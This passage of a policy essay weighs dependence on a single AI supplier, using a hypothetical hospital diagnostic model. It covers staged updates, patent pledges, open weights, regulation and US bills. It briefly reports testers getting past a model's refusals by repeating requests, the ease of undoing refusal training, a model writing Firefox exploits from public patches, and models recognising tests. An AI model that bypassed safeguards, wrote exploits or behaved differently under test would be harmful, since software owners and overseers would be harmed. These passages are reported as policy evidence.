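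Updates should go out in stages, for example to two hospitals for a day, ten for a week, and then the rest. This would quickly reveal a crash like CrowdStrike's, but it could easily miss a loss of accuracy. Suppose each hospital scans ten patients with tumours a week, and an update doubles the miss rate from 2% to 4%. The first two hospitals would go from 0.4 expected misses a week to 0.8, which nobody would notice. If the hospitals first ran the new version on 2,000 stored scans with known tumours, they would see about 80 misses, compared with about 40 for the old version. They should withhold the diagnoses from the model's owner so that it cannot train the model on them.

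Staging also delays repairs. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, as they were with PHP, waiting a week may be more dangerous than installing a faulty update. The contract should therefore specify who can skip the stages in an emergency and require the owner to keep the previous version ready in case the repair fails.

A second supplier should use a different base model from the first. A base model is the general model that a supplier adapts into its own product. Each supplier should name its base model in the contract and give notice before changing it, because an update could otherwise put both products on the same one. The assessor should then run both products on the same stored scans and count the tumours that both miss. This count is more useful than either product's accuracy alone or a list of differences in how the companies built them.

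The hospitals could also divide their routine work, with 50 using each product. If each product had a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere, the chance of a large failure would roughly double to 2%, but each failure would affect 50 hospitals instead of 100. The chance of losing both products in the same year would be 0.01% if their failures were independent, and higher if they shared a cause. Fifty hospitals are still far more than the spare radiologists could cover, so each supplier would need enough capacity to take over the other's half. If the second product is clearly less accurate, its 50 hospitals would miss more tumours every year, so it would be better to keep that product on standby.

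## Opening the technology to others

A second supplier can serve the 100 hospitals only if it knows how to build a diagnostic model and has the legal right to sell one. The owner of the first model could help with either, and a government can sometimes force it to. The owner could open several things, which differ in what outsiders gain and whether the owner can reverse the decision.

| What the owner opens | What others gain | Can the owner take it back? |
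|---|---|---|
| A patent | The right to use an invention | Depends on the terms |
| A safety method | Knowledge of how it works | No, though a patent may still stop them using it |
| Test data | A way to compare models | No |
| Paid access to the model | Its answers | Yes |
| The weights | A working copy to run, inspect and alter | No |

### Who sets the price

In a patent pledge, the owner publicly promises not to enforce certain patents. Users normally pay nothing, and the owner alone decides the conditions.

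Before adopting a standard, standards bodies often ask members for a different promise, to license any patent that users will need on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Contreras (2014) groups these commitments with patent pledges. The owner and each user negotiate the royalty, and a court may set it if they cannot agree. They can disagree widely about what price is reasonable. In *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013), Motorola had asked for royalties that Microsoft put at more than $4 billion a year, and the judge set rates that came to about $1.8 million. FRAND terms bind only owners who made the promise, so a firm that stayed out of the standards body could still refuse to license its patents.

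A compulsory licence does not need the owner's consent. The US Clean Air Act provides for a kind that would have suited the table-saw dispute. According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7608*, a company must need the patent to meet certain emission rules and have no reasonable alternative, and the lack of a licence must threaten competition. The Attorney General can then ask a federal court to order a licence, and the court sets reasonable terms after a hearing (FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 7608*). Under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, the company must first have tried to get a licence voluntarily. Each application can cover only one patent, so the process would be slow against an owner with as many patents as SawStop.

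The European Union has had its own compulsory licence since 19 January 2026, according to Chambers' *New EU regulation on compulsory licenses in crisis or emergency situations*. The European Commission can grant one only after the EU has declared a crisis and the invention's owner has had a chance to comment. The invention must be necessary to supply crisis products, and there must be no other way to secure them in time, including a voluntary deal. The Commission sets the payment. The regulation's preamble lists the factors, including the licensee's expected revenue, what two reasonable parties would have agreed on, any public money that helped pay for the invention, and how much of its development cost the owner has already recovered.

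Neither law would do much for the hospitals. The American one concerns air pollution, and the EU regulation applies only in a declared emergency, which a diagnostic monopoly usually is not. The European Parliament's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* (2025) notes that even in a crisis, the regulation does not oblige anyone to disclose trade secrets. A rival could therefore use the owner's patents but would not get the weights or the training data. Google's transformer patent has not kept competitors out of the market, so a licence to such a patent may be worth little to them.

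### Promises with conditions

Pledges are quicker than court orders, but users have to trust them. In 2014 the carmaker Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". According to Murgitroyd's *Electric vehicle patent pledges*, the pledge excludes companies that have challenged a Tesla patent or sold a "knock-off" product, and Tesla states that the pledge is neither a licence nor a waiver of its rights.

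Wang (2025), in *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation*, studied the effect of Tesla's patent pledge using patent and company data from 2009 to 2019. Inventions that cited Tesla's patents became more similar to Tesla's own technology, but the number of new inventions by other firms did not rise meaningfully. Wang suggests that the pledge's vague condition may have discouraged firms.

OpenAI's pledge is vaguer still. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, unless somebody threatens it with a claim, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". A competitor that takes OpenAI's customers harms it in one sense, and OpenAI would first decide whether that counts. Crouch (2024), in *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, thought the ambiguities might make the pledge more a public relations move than a real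 commitment. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (2025), a legal analysis, adds that the pledge has no explicit time limits, which makes it harder to rely on. OpenAI also gives up little by making the pledge, since it has not patented its model architectures.

Even a clear promise may not last. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna pledged not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it made the promise permanent for vaccines supplied to 92 poorer countries and, by its own account, ended it for rich ones. It then sued Pfizer and BioNTech for damages on all sales of their vaccine after 8 March 2022, though it did not try to take the vaccine off the market (JUVE Patent's *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*).

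In July 2024 the High Court in London decided that Moderna had validly withdrawn the pledge 14 months before the World Health Organization declared the pandemic over. Contreras (2024) explains in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* that the judge relied on the standard warning about "forward-looking statements" that American companies attach to press releases, which he took to mean that Moderna could change its mind. Contreras thinks this gave far too much weight to boilerplate that companies include to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. The judge left open whether a firm could hold Moderna to the pledge if it had been harmed by relying on it, but found no evidence that Pfizer and BioNTech had relied on it in this way.

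A vendor that wants to build a patented safeguard into its diagnostic product should ask for a signed, fixed-term licence, which also binds anyone who later buys the patent. If the owner refuses to sign what it has announced in a press release, the vendor has reason to doubt that the owner will honour the announcement.

### What Volvo gave up

The usual example of a company opening a safety patent is Volvo's three-point seat belt. Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at Saab, joined Volvo in 1958 and designed a belt that held both the chest and the hips and that a driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo Cars wrote in 2009 that it had "immediately" made the patent available to all car makers. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* puts the decision around 1963, by which time all Volvos had the belts in front. (A popular quotation, in which the company calls the belt worth more as a free life-saving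 tool than as a source of profit, dates from a 2013 article, as the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found.)

Volvo gave up royalties, but none of these accounts gives a figure. Its US patent was issued in July 1962 and would have lasted 17 years under the law of the time. Americans bought roughly ten million new cars a year in the 1970s, so a royalty of $1 per car could have brought in about $10 million a year.

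Volvo might have struggled to collect even that. An earlier three-point belt existed, and according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether Bohlin's was new. Car makers also had alternatives. Andréasson and Bäckström (2000), in *The seat belt*, report that engineers at Vattenfall, Sweden's state power board, developed the belt most widely used in Europe in the late 1950s and 1960s, though Vattenfall published the book and had an interest in its own reputation. Volvo also got something in return, because it was already promoting itself as the maker of safe cars, as Priceonomics points out.

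Volvo's future power over competitors was probably the most valuable thing it gave up. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which helped persuade US regulators to require lap and shoulder belts in front seats. Volvo had opened the patent by then, whereas SawStop offered to open only one of its patents, and only once its rule took effect.

Free use of the patent removed one obstacle to seat belt use, but evidence, regulation and fines were needed to remove the others. Bohlin had to go on a long lecture tour of the United States to win over what Volvo (1999) called "a negative auto industry" and equally negative customers. Germany made wearing a seat belt compulsory in 1976, but only about 60% of people wore one until the government introduced a fine in 1984, when the share rose to over 90% (DPMA's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*).

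A seat belt is unusually easy to share because a competent engineer can see how it works by looking at it. But to copy a diagnostic model, a rival needs either its weights or the data and computing power to train another.

### The case for publishing the weights

Outsiders can learn much more from a model's weights than from its answers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, says the institute uses open weights in some of its safety research. An independent laboratory with the weights of the diagnostic model could run millions of scans through it without revealing to the owner what it was testing. The laboratory could also be sure it was testing the version the hospitals used.

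Hospitals could run an open model on their own computers, so patients' scans would never leave the building, and no supplier could change or withdraw the model. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June, a hospital with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. Several companies could also host the same model, so a hospital could change hosts without retesting everything.

Competition between hosts and developers can lower prices, but the savings vary widely. In AISI's tests, one long run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far in the test. The investor Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

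Open models have also become good enough to be real alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model in early 2025. By August 2026 they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, recommends supporting open-source AI to counter the dominance of a few firms, but only for systems that are "deemed safe".

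However, publishing a model does not remove every dependence on one company. Vendors that adapt the same open model still share its faults, and the developer can choose not to publish the next version. Much of the distribution also goes through one website, Hugging Face. The section on competition law covers its purchase by Nvidia. A hospital that has a model's weights may also be unable to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary hospital server has.

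### The case against

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every safeguard that requires the developer to run the model. It can no longer filter requests, ban a user, repair a weakness in every copy or withdraw the model. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by repeating the request a few times.

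Closed models are not secure either, as AISI's partial success against Fable 5's safeguards showed, but their owners can at least repair them.

The abilities at stake already exist. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers publish their repairs before the finished update reaches users. Researchers had GLM 5.3 study repairs that were public but not yet released to users, and it produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its provider would have a chance to notice.

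Misuse is harder to trace when the model runs on a private machine, because no supplier keeps a record of the requests. Cloud companies could still watch for suspicious customers while a model needs a data centre. This safeguard may not last long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year. This argument is based on how the systems work, and nobody has a reliable count of untraced misuse.

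Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The dispute is partly about how fast defenders can install fixes, and Papadatos is probably right about hospitals with old software and few technicians.

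Government oversight is not yet well suited to these risks. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but apparently not of open ones.

### How much time the lag buys

Publishing a model's weights adds little danger if equally capable weights are already available, but much more if nobody else would have published equally capable ones for a year. An assessor therefore needs to know how far open models trail the best closed models.

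By early December 2026, a broad range of open-weight models was available. The Chinese company Moonshot had followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

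| What was compared | Date | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Judging furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

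The shorter lag estimates can understate how far open models trail the best closed ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long before an open model's release a closed model had reached the same score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

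Public tests also seem to overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may have trained on the public questions or chosen their methods to suit them, though the private tests may simply measure different skills.

The lag between closed and open models limits what a leading firm can achieve by withholding its weights. If hospitals need nine months to repair a flaw that the firm's new model can find, and an equally capable open model appears after six, withholding the weights cuts their exposure from nine months to three, provided that repairs start immediately. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. It found that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen for most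 of 2025, but warned that open models might take longer to match the latest jumps in closed models.

The trade-off is different for a developer that is behind. By Raschka's figures, Ergo was nearly three months further behind the closed leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone could already get stronger general abilities from Kimi. By that measure, Amazon added a supplier without adding much danger. The comparison would need repeating for each dangerous ability, because a model that is weaker in general can still be stronger in one field.

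An open equivalent of the diagnostic model could take much longer to appear if only the owner has the training records. Withholding the weights would then prevent misuse for longer, but also prolong the hospitals' dependence on one firm. A model that only reads scans is of little use to an attacker, so the case for publishing it is much stronger than for a model that can write attacks on software.

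### Opening the tools and keeping the model

A firm could publish its safety tools and keep its most capable model closed. Some companies already release such tools. Cisco, for example, has published Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in computer code. Volvo Cars did something similar with data. In its sixtieth year of selling the three-point seat belt, it put its safety research into a digital library and urged the rest of the industry to use it.

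A safety tool is useful to others only if it works with their models. Bohlin's belt fits any car with suitable anchor points, but many AI safeguards are designed for one model. Suppose the diagnostic firm sends a scan to a radiologist whenever its model is less than 80% confident, and this catches nine in ten of the tumours the model would otherwise miss. A rival's model might be 95% confident in most of its mistakes, so the same rule might catch only two in ten. The rival can reuse the idea, but it needs scans with known diagnoses to find its own cut-off. Even then, the rule may not work if its model's confidence has little to do with its accuracy.

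Some safety methods transfer between developers more easily than others. Developers can put a filter that reads users' requests in front of almost any model, and they can reuse another developer's examples for refusal training. A method that looks for warning signs in a model's internal calculations is harder to transfer because it needs access to those calculations, and developers usually have to refit it for each model.

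Test data is useful for evaluating any model, but publishing it lets developers train on the answers. The hospitals would do better to keep their stored scans private, have an independent laboratory test any supplier's model on them, and publish only the results.

Some safety tools also help attackers. The Firefox experiment worked because a published patch shows where the flaw is. Similarly, a person with their own copy of a filter can keep testing requests until one gets through. A firm can reduce this risk by sharing such tools with other developers only under contract and publishing the rest.

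Safety tools are worth sharing, particularly when they are hard to misuse and come with instructions for adapting them to other models. Sharing them helps developers who are already careful, but others can ignore them. It also leaves the hospitals dependent on one supplier. To reduce that dependence without publishing the weights, the hospitals could ask for escrow, in which an independent company holds a current copy of the model and releases it to them if the owner stops serving them. The copy would have to include the software that runs the model, and someone should check once a year that it works.

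### Paying for the next safeguard

Firms will invent fewer safeguards if they expect to have to give them away. Suppose a new checking method would cost the diagnostic firm $5 million to develop and earn it $4 million in extra sales of its own model. The firm will develop the method only if it expects to earn more than $1 million from other users. Twenty competitors paying $100,000 each for a licence would bring in $2 million, which is enough. But if a regulator is likely to order the firm to license the method for free, the firm will not develop it, and neither the firm nor its competitors will have the safeguard.

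A compulsory licence with a fair payment avoids this, but the payment has to cover failed projects as well as the successful one. If only one project in four works and each costs $5 million, the successful one must earn $20 million for the firm to break even. A regulator that considered only the cost of the successful method would set the royalty too low. The EU's list of factors allows a regulator to count the failures, since it includes what a reasonable owner would have asked for in a voluntary deal.

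Voluntary pledges are less of a threat, because the owner can choose what to give up and may gain a better reputation or a larger market in return. Wang found that the intensity and quality of Tesla's innovation did not change noticeably after its patent pledge, while the number of patents rose by more than 130%. Wang interprets the increase as an attempt to extend the reach of Tesla's intellectual property. However, the pledge's conditions left Tesla with a good deal of control over its patents, so a company that gave its patents up completely might behave differently.

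The buyers could also pay for openness directly. In the example above, the firm is $1 million short of covering its costs, or $10,000 for each of the 100 hospitals. Before development starts, the hospitals could offer slightly more than that on condition that the firm licenses the method free to every other supplier and provides instructions for adapting it. The firm would make a small profit, and a rival could enter the market without paying for a safeguard that the hospitals had already bought.

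## Regulating the owner or taking the technology into public hands

Paying for openness works only if the owner accepts the offer. If it refuses, a government can regulate how the private owner uses the technology or take over the work. The options range from treating the owner as a utility, the mildest form of control, to allowing only one developer and putting it under public control, the most drastic.

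### Treating the owner as a utility

Governments often let a single company run a town's water pipes or power lines, on condition that it serves everyone at a reasonable price. Vipra and Korinek propose similar duties for the producers of the most advanced models: reasonable prices, equal access, disclosure, and minimum standards of quality, including safety, reliability and privacy. They would also apply professional rules equally to people and AI, so a radiologist's duties would also apply to a diagnostic model. They accept that this might reduce the use of AI in some fields.

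To enforce equal access, a regulator has to compare what different customers receive. It could send the same scans through several vendors' accounts and record the answers, waiting times and prices. This matters most if the owner also sells a diagnostic product, because the owner could give competing vendors an older version or slower service.

But an owner can have good reasons to treat customers differently. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and a strict equal-access rule would have forced it to choose between releasing the model to everyone and releasing it to nobody. A regulator therefore has to allow differences in access that protect the public. The owner can then present a commercial preference as a safety measure, and the regulator needs enough technical knowledge to tell the difference.

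Price control also affects safety. If the regulator lets the owner charge its costs plus 10%, an owner that spends $20 million on safety can charge $22 million for it, so it has no reason to skimp. But it earns more from an expensive test than from a cheaper one that works equally well. Amir and colleagues found that a fixed price makes the owner provide too little quality, so a regulator that fixes the price also needs to set a minimum standard.

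The regulator then has to measure quality well, because the owner will concentrate on whatever is measured. Suppose the regulator checks only the overall miss rate, which is 2%, and one rare kind of tumour makes up 1% of cases. An update that made the model miss every such tumour would raise the overall rate only to about 3%. The regulator should therefore set separate miss-rate limits for different tumours and patient groups. It should also test the products that hospitals actually use, since Tsoy's model predicts that vendors may do less safety work when a rule makes the provider do more.

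Utility-style duties suit the hospital model fairly well, because its mistakes happen often enough for the regulator to count them and correct the owner after a bad year. These duties work much less well for a model that could help somebody build a weapon, because its first serious failure might be catastrophic.

### Approval before release

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei explains that more detailed rules seemed premature, because regulators often lack the information they need and the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is difficult to control. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his model.

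Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

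This requires a regulator to measure what a model could do in the wrong hands and whether its safeguards would hold. Aircraft are easier to test because a wing behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected, whereas Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models increasingly recognise tests. AI regulators also have no record of catastrophes to learn from comparable to aviation's long record of accidents.

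Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, 10 of which are too dangerous to release, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous models but fails 5% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 9 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, and let one dangerous model through. Only about 15% of the blocked models would be dangerous, so developers would often be right to complain, and the regulator might start to dismiss the warnings. A second, independent test of every blocked model would help if it made different mistakes from the first.

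A fixed list of tests can also miss new dangers. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this in its own voluntary framework. He thinks a rigid list could easily lead a company to put 95% of its compliance effort into requirements that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the largest risks.

Approval takes time as well. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process. AI develops too quickly for a process that long. If approval took six months, and somebody published the weights of an equally capable model after four months, the last two months of review would protect almost nobody. To prevent this, the rule would also have to cover open-weight models, including those from foreign developers that the regulator cannot inspect.

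### Two proposals for Congress

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Anthropic privately circulated its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Both would make developers use outside evaluators and would let the government block some dangerous models. They differ in who may evaluate a model and who decides to block it.

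The table uses the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a federal licence | Organisations that certify themselves |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | A new official in the Commerce Department | Nobody, unless Congress passes another law |
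| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Role of the courts | Review the Secretary's order afterwards | Decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators |
| State laws | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

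The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers. Every developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) must publish a report on it before or at release. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and has had more than $50 million in revenue, must also publish a safety framework and have it audited every year. Only developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue must hire a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

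An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewing the final order requires a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model that imminently threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same thresholds. But under Anthropic's draft, the Department would have to make a detailed case in court, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and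 the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic had already faced the June suspension order and the supply-chain designation, so there is a reasonable argument for involving a court first. A judge who had to approve such orders could stop an official from punishing a company for its opinions. But a full court case could take too long if a model were helping somebody attack a power grid. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order handles urgent cases better, although it requires trusting the Secretary for 45 days.

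Self-certification is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, as New York's garages did for drivers. It is also weaker than Amodei's own proposal in June, under which the government would authorise and inspect private evaluators. Hashim, however, considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

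A licence alone would not solve the problem, since New York licensed its garages too. The FRONTIER Act would add some protection by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had identified the fault and the developer failed to act on its advice. The Department could also order another assessment to check the first, which is the bill's closest equivalent to sending a second inspector to retest a car. However, developers would still choose their evaluators, and nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

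Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing evaluators will keep improving their methods, whereas rules written into law would soon be out of date. This argument is plausible only if the best evaluators win the business. If the technology had a sole owner, every evaluator would depend on the same customer and have a strong reason to please it. The regulator could instead assign the evaluator and pay it from a fee charged to the owner.

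Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators must also make a very difficult judgement, because a model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm has an expected loss of $5 billion, so it would pass if its benefits were worth $6 billion and fail if they were worth $4 billion. The public loses little when a model is blocked if four others do the same work, but a sole owner's model has no replacement. Evaluators who took this into account would let a sole owner run a greater risk than one of five competitors, and the bill's definition does not specify whether they should.

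The bill would change almost nothing for the 100 hospitals. A model that only reads scans is not general enough to count as a frontier model. Even if it were built on one, missed tumours would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many patients died. The bill covers AI that helps with weapons, commits crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Ordinary medical regulation would have to cover missed tumours.

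Neither proposal is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to work on the text that month and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Republican senators then blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, and on 29 September AI executives instead signed a safety accord with President Trump, one of several voluntary measures (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

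Anthropic said it would revise its draft bill after safety advocates attacked it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state rules.

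### Do safety rules protect large firms?

When Amodei published his proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has repeatedly accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a start-up with ten employees could not staff a complicated compliance programme. He compares the proposal to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

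Fixed testing costs do burden smaller developers more. If testing costs $30 million per model, it adds 1% to a $3 billion training cost and 50% to a $60 million one. The table-saw rule threatened small manufacturers in the same way.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has tried to favour rules that slow the largest developers and spare smaller ones, often through exemptions based on revenue or training costs. The FRONTIER Act, which is not Anthropic's bill, takes the same approach. Miller's ten-person start-up would not need a licensed evaluator or even an annual audit under the Act. It might have to publish a report, a much smaller burden, if it adapted a very large open-weight model, because the bill counts the calculations used in the original training.

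In a broader reply to Sacks, Fortune's AI editor Kahn notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow many safety rules. Large chains probably find compliance easier, but the public is better off with food-safety rules. The car industry is more concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

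These examples show that safety rules can coexist with competition, but not how many more firms there would have been without the rules. A restaurant is also much cheaper to open than an AI laboratory. In aviation, which Amodei chose as his model, two companies make most of the world's large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner is probably a bigger reason for this than certification, but certification adds to the cost. Frontier AI is already more like airliner manufacturing than the restaurant business, so expensive rules are more likely to drive out one of its few competitors.

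Critics of Anthropic's October draft made nearly the opposite complaint, that its rules were too weak. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. A large firm can benefit from rules that burden its rivals or from rules that barely restrain it. An assessor should therefore look at how much each clause burdens the firm and how much it burdens a newcomer, whatever the firm says about its motives.

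Capture can also happen after a law has passed. Vipra and Korinek expect it to grow as the market becomes more concentrated. If only one company understands a model, the regulator will depend on that company for information and will probably hire some of its former engineers. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would have to report their funding and check their staff's ties to the industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether evaluators were independent. The bill's rules for evaluators include no similar check on the Commerce Department's own staff.

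### Why a newcomer needs less data

Exempting small developers makes it easier for them to enter the market, and *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) calculates how large this effect can be. In its model, an established company and a newcomer each train an AI system, and the newcomer can enter the market once its system performs at least as well as the established company's. Either company's reputation suffers if its safety violations exceed a limit, but the newcomer's limit is looser because the public and regulators watch it less closely.

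For every question, one answer performs best and another is safest. A company labels a fraction α of its training data with the best-performing answers and the rest with the safest ones. With unlimited data, its system learns a blend of the two. If the mean squared difference between the two kinds of answer is 100, the system's errors are

performance error = (1 − *α*)² × 100

safety error = *α*² × 100

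Suppose the incumbent's safety error must not exceed 36. The incumbent chooses *α* = 0.6, which leaves a performance error of 16. More data cannot reduce the performance error, because it comes from training on the safer answers.

A newcomer with no safety limit can set *α* = 1, so its only error comes from having too little data. A finite amount of data is enough to bring that error down to the required 16, even though the incumbent has an infinite amount.

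To see what happens when the newcomer also has a safety limit, suppose that training on *N* examples adds 1,000/√*N* to its performance error. (This is simpler than the formula Jagadeesan and colleagues derive, but it behaves similarly.)

| Newcomer's safety limit | *α* | Performance error with unlimited data | Examples needed to match the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 3,900 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 4 | 6,900 |
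| 49 | 0.7 | 9 | 20,400 |
| 38.4 | 0.62 | 14.4 | 411,000 |
| 36, the same as the incumbent's | 0.6 | 16 | No finite number |

The amount of data needed rises even faster in the full model. With settings based on real language models, halving the difference between the two companies' safety limits multiplies it by about 8 at first, then by about 15, and by still more when the limits are very close.

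Jagadeesan and colleagues also consider an incumbent with limited data. At first, the newcomer needs data in proportion to what the incumbent has. Beyond a certain point, multiplying the incumbent's data by 16 multiplies the newcomer's requirement by only 8. Eventually, more data for the incumbent doesn't change the newcomer's requirement, because the incumbent's safety limit holds it back.

In this simple model, AI systems are linear formulas, customers care only about performance, and safety matters only when a company exceeds its limit. The model measures how easily a newcomer can enter the market, not whether users or anyone else would be better off.

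Regulators face a dilemma. If everyone must meet the same safety standard, a newcomer loses the advantage that would have let it compete with far less data. If newcomers get a looser standard, some will win customers because they are less safe. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose unequal rules. One of them, Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. The Secretary could suspend a smaller developer's model too, but no licensed evaluator would be watching it, so any warning would probably have to come from the developer.

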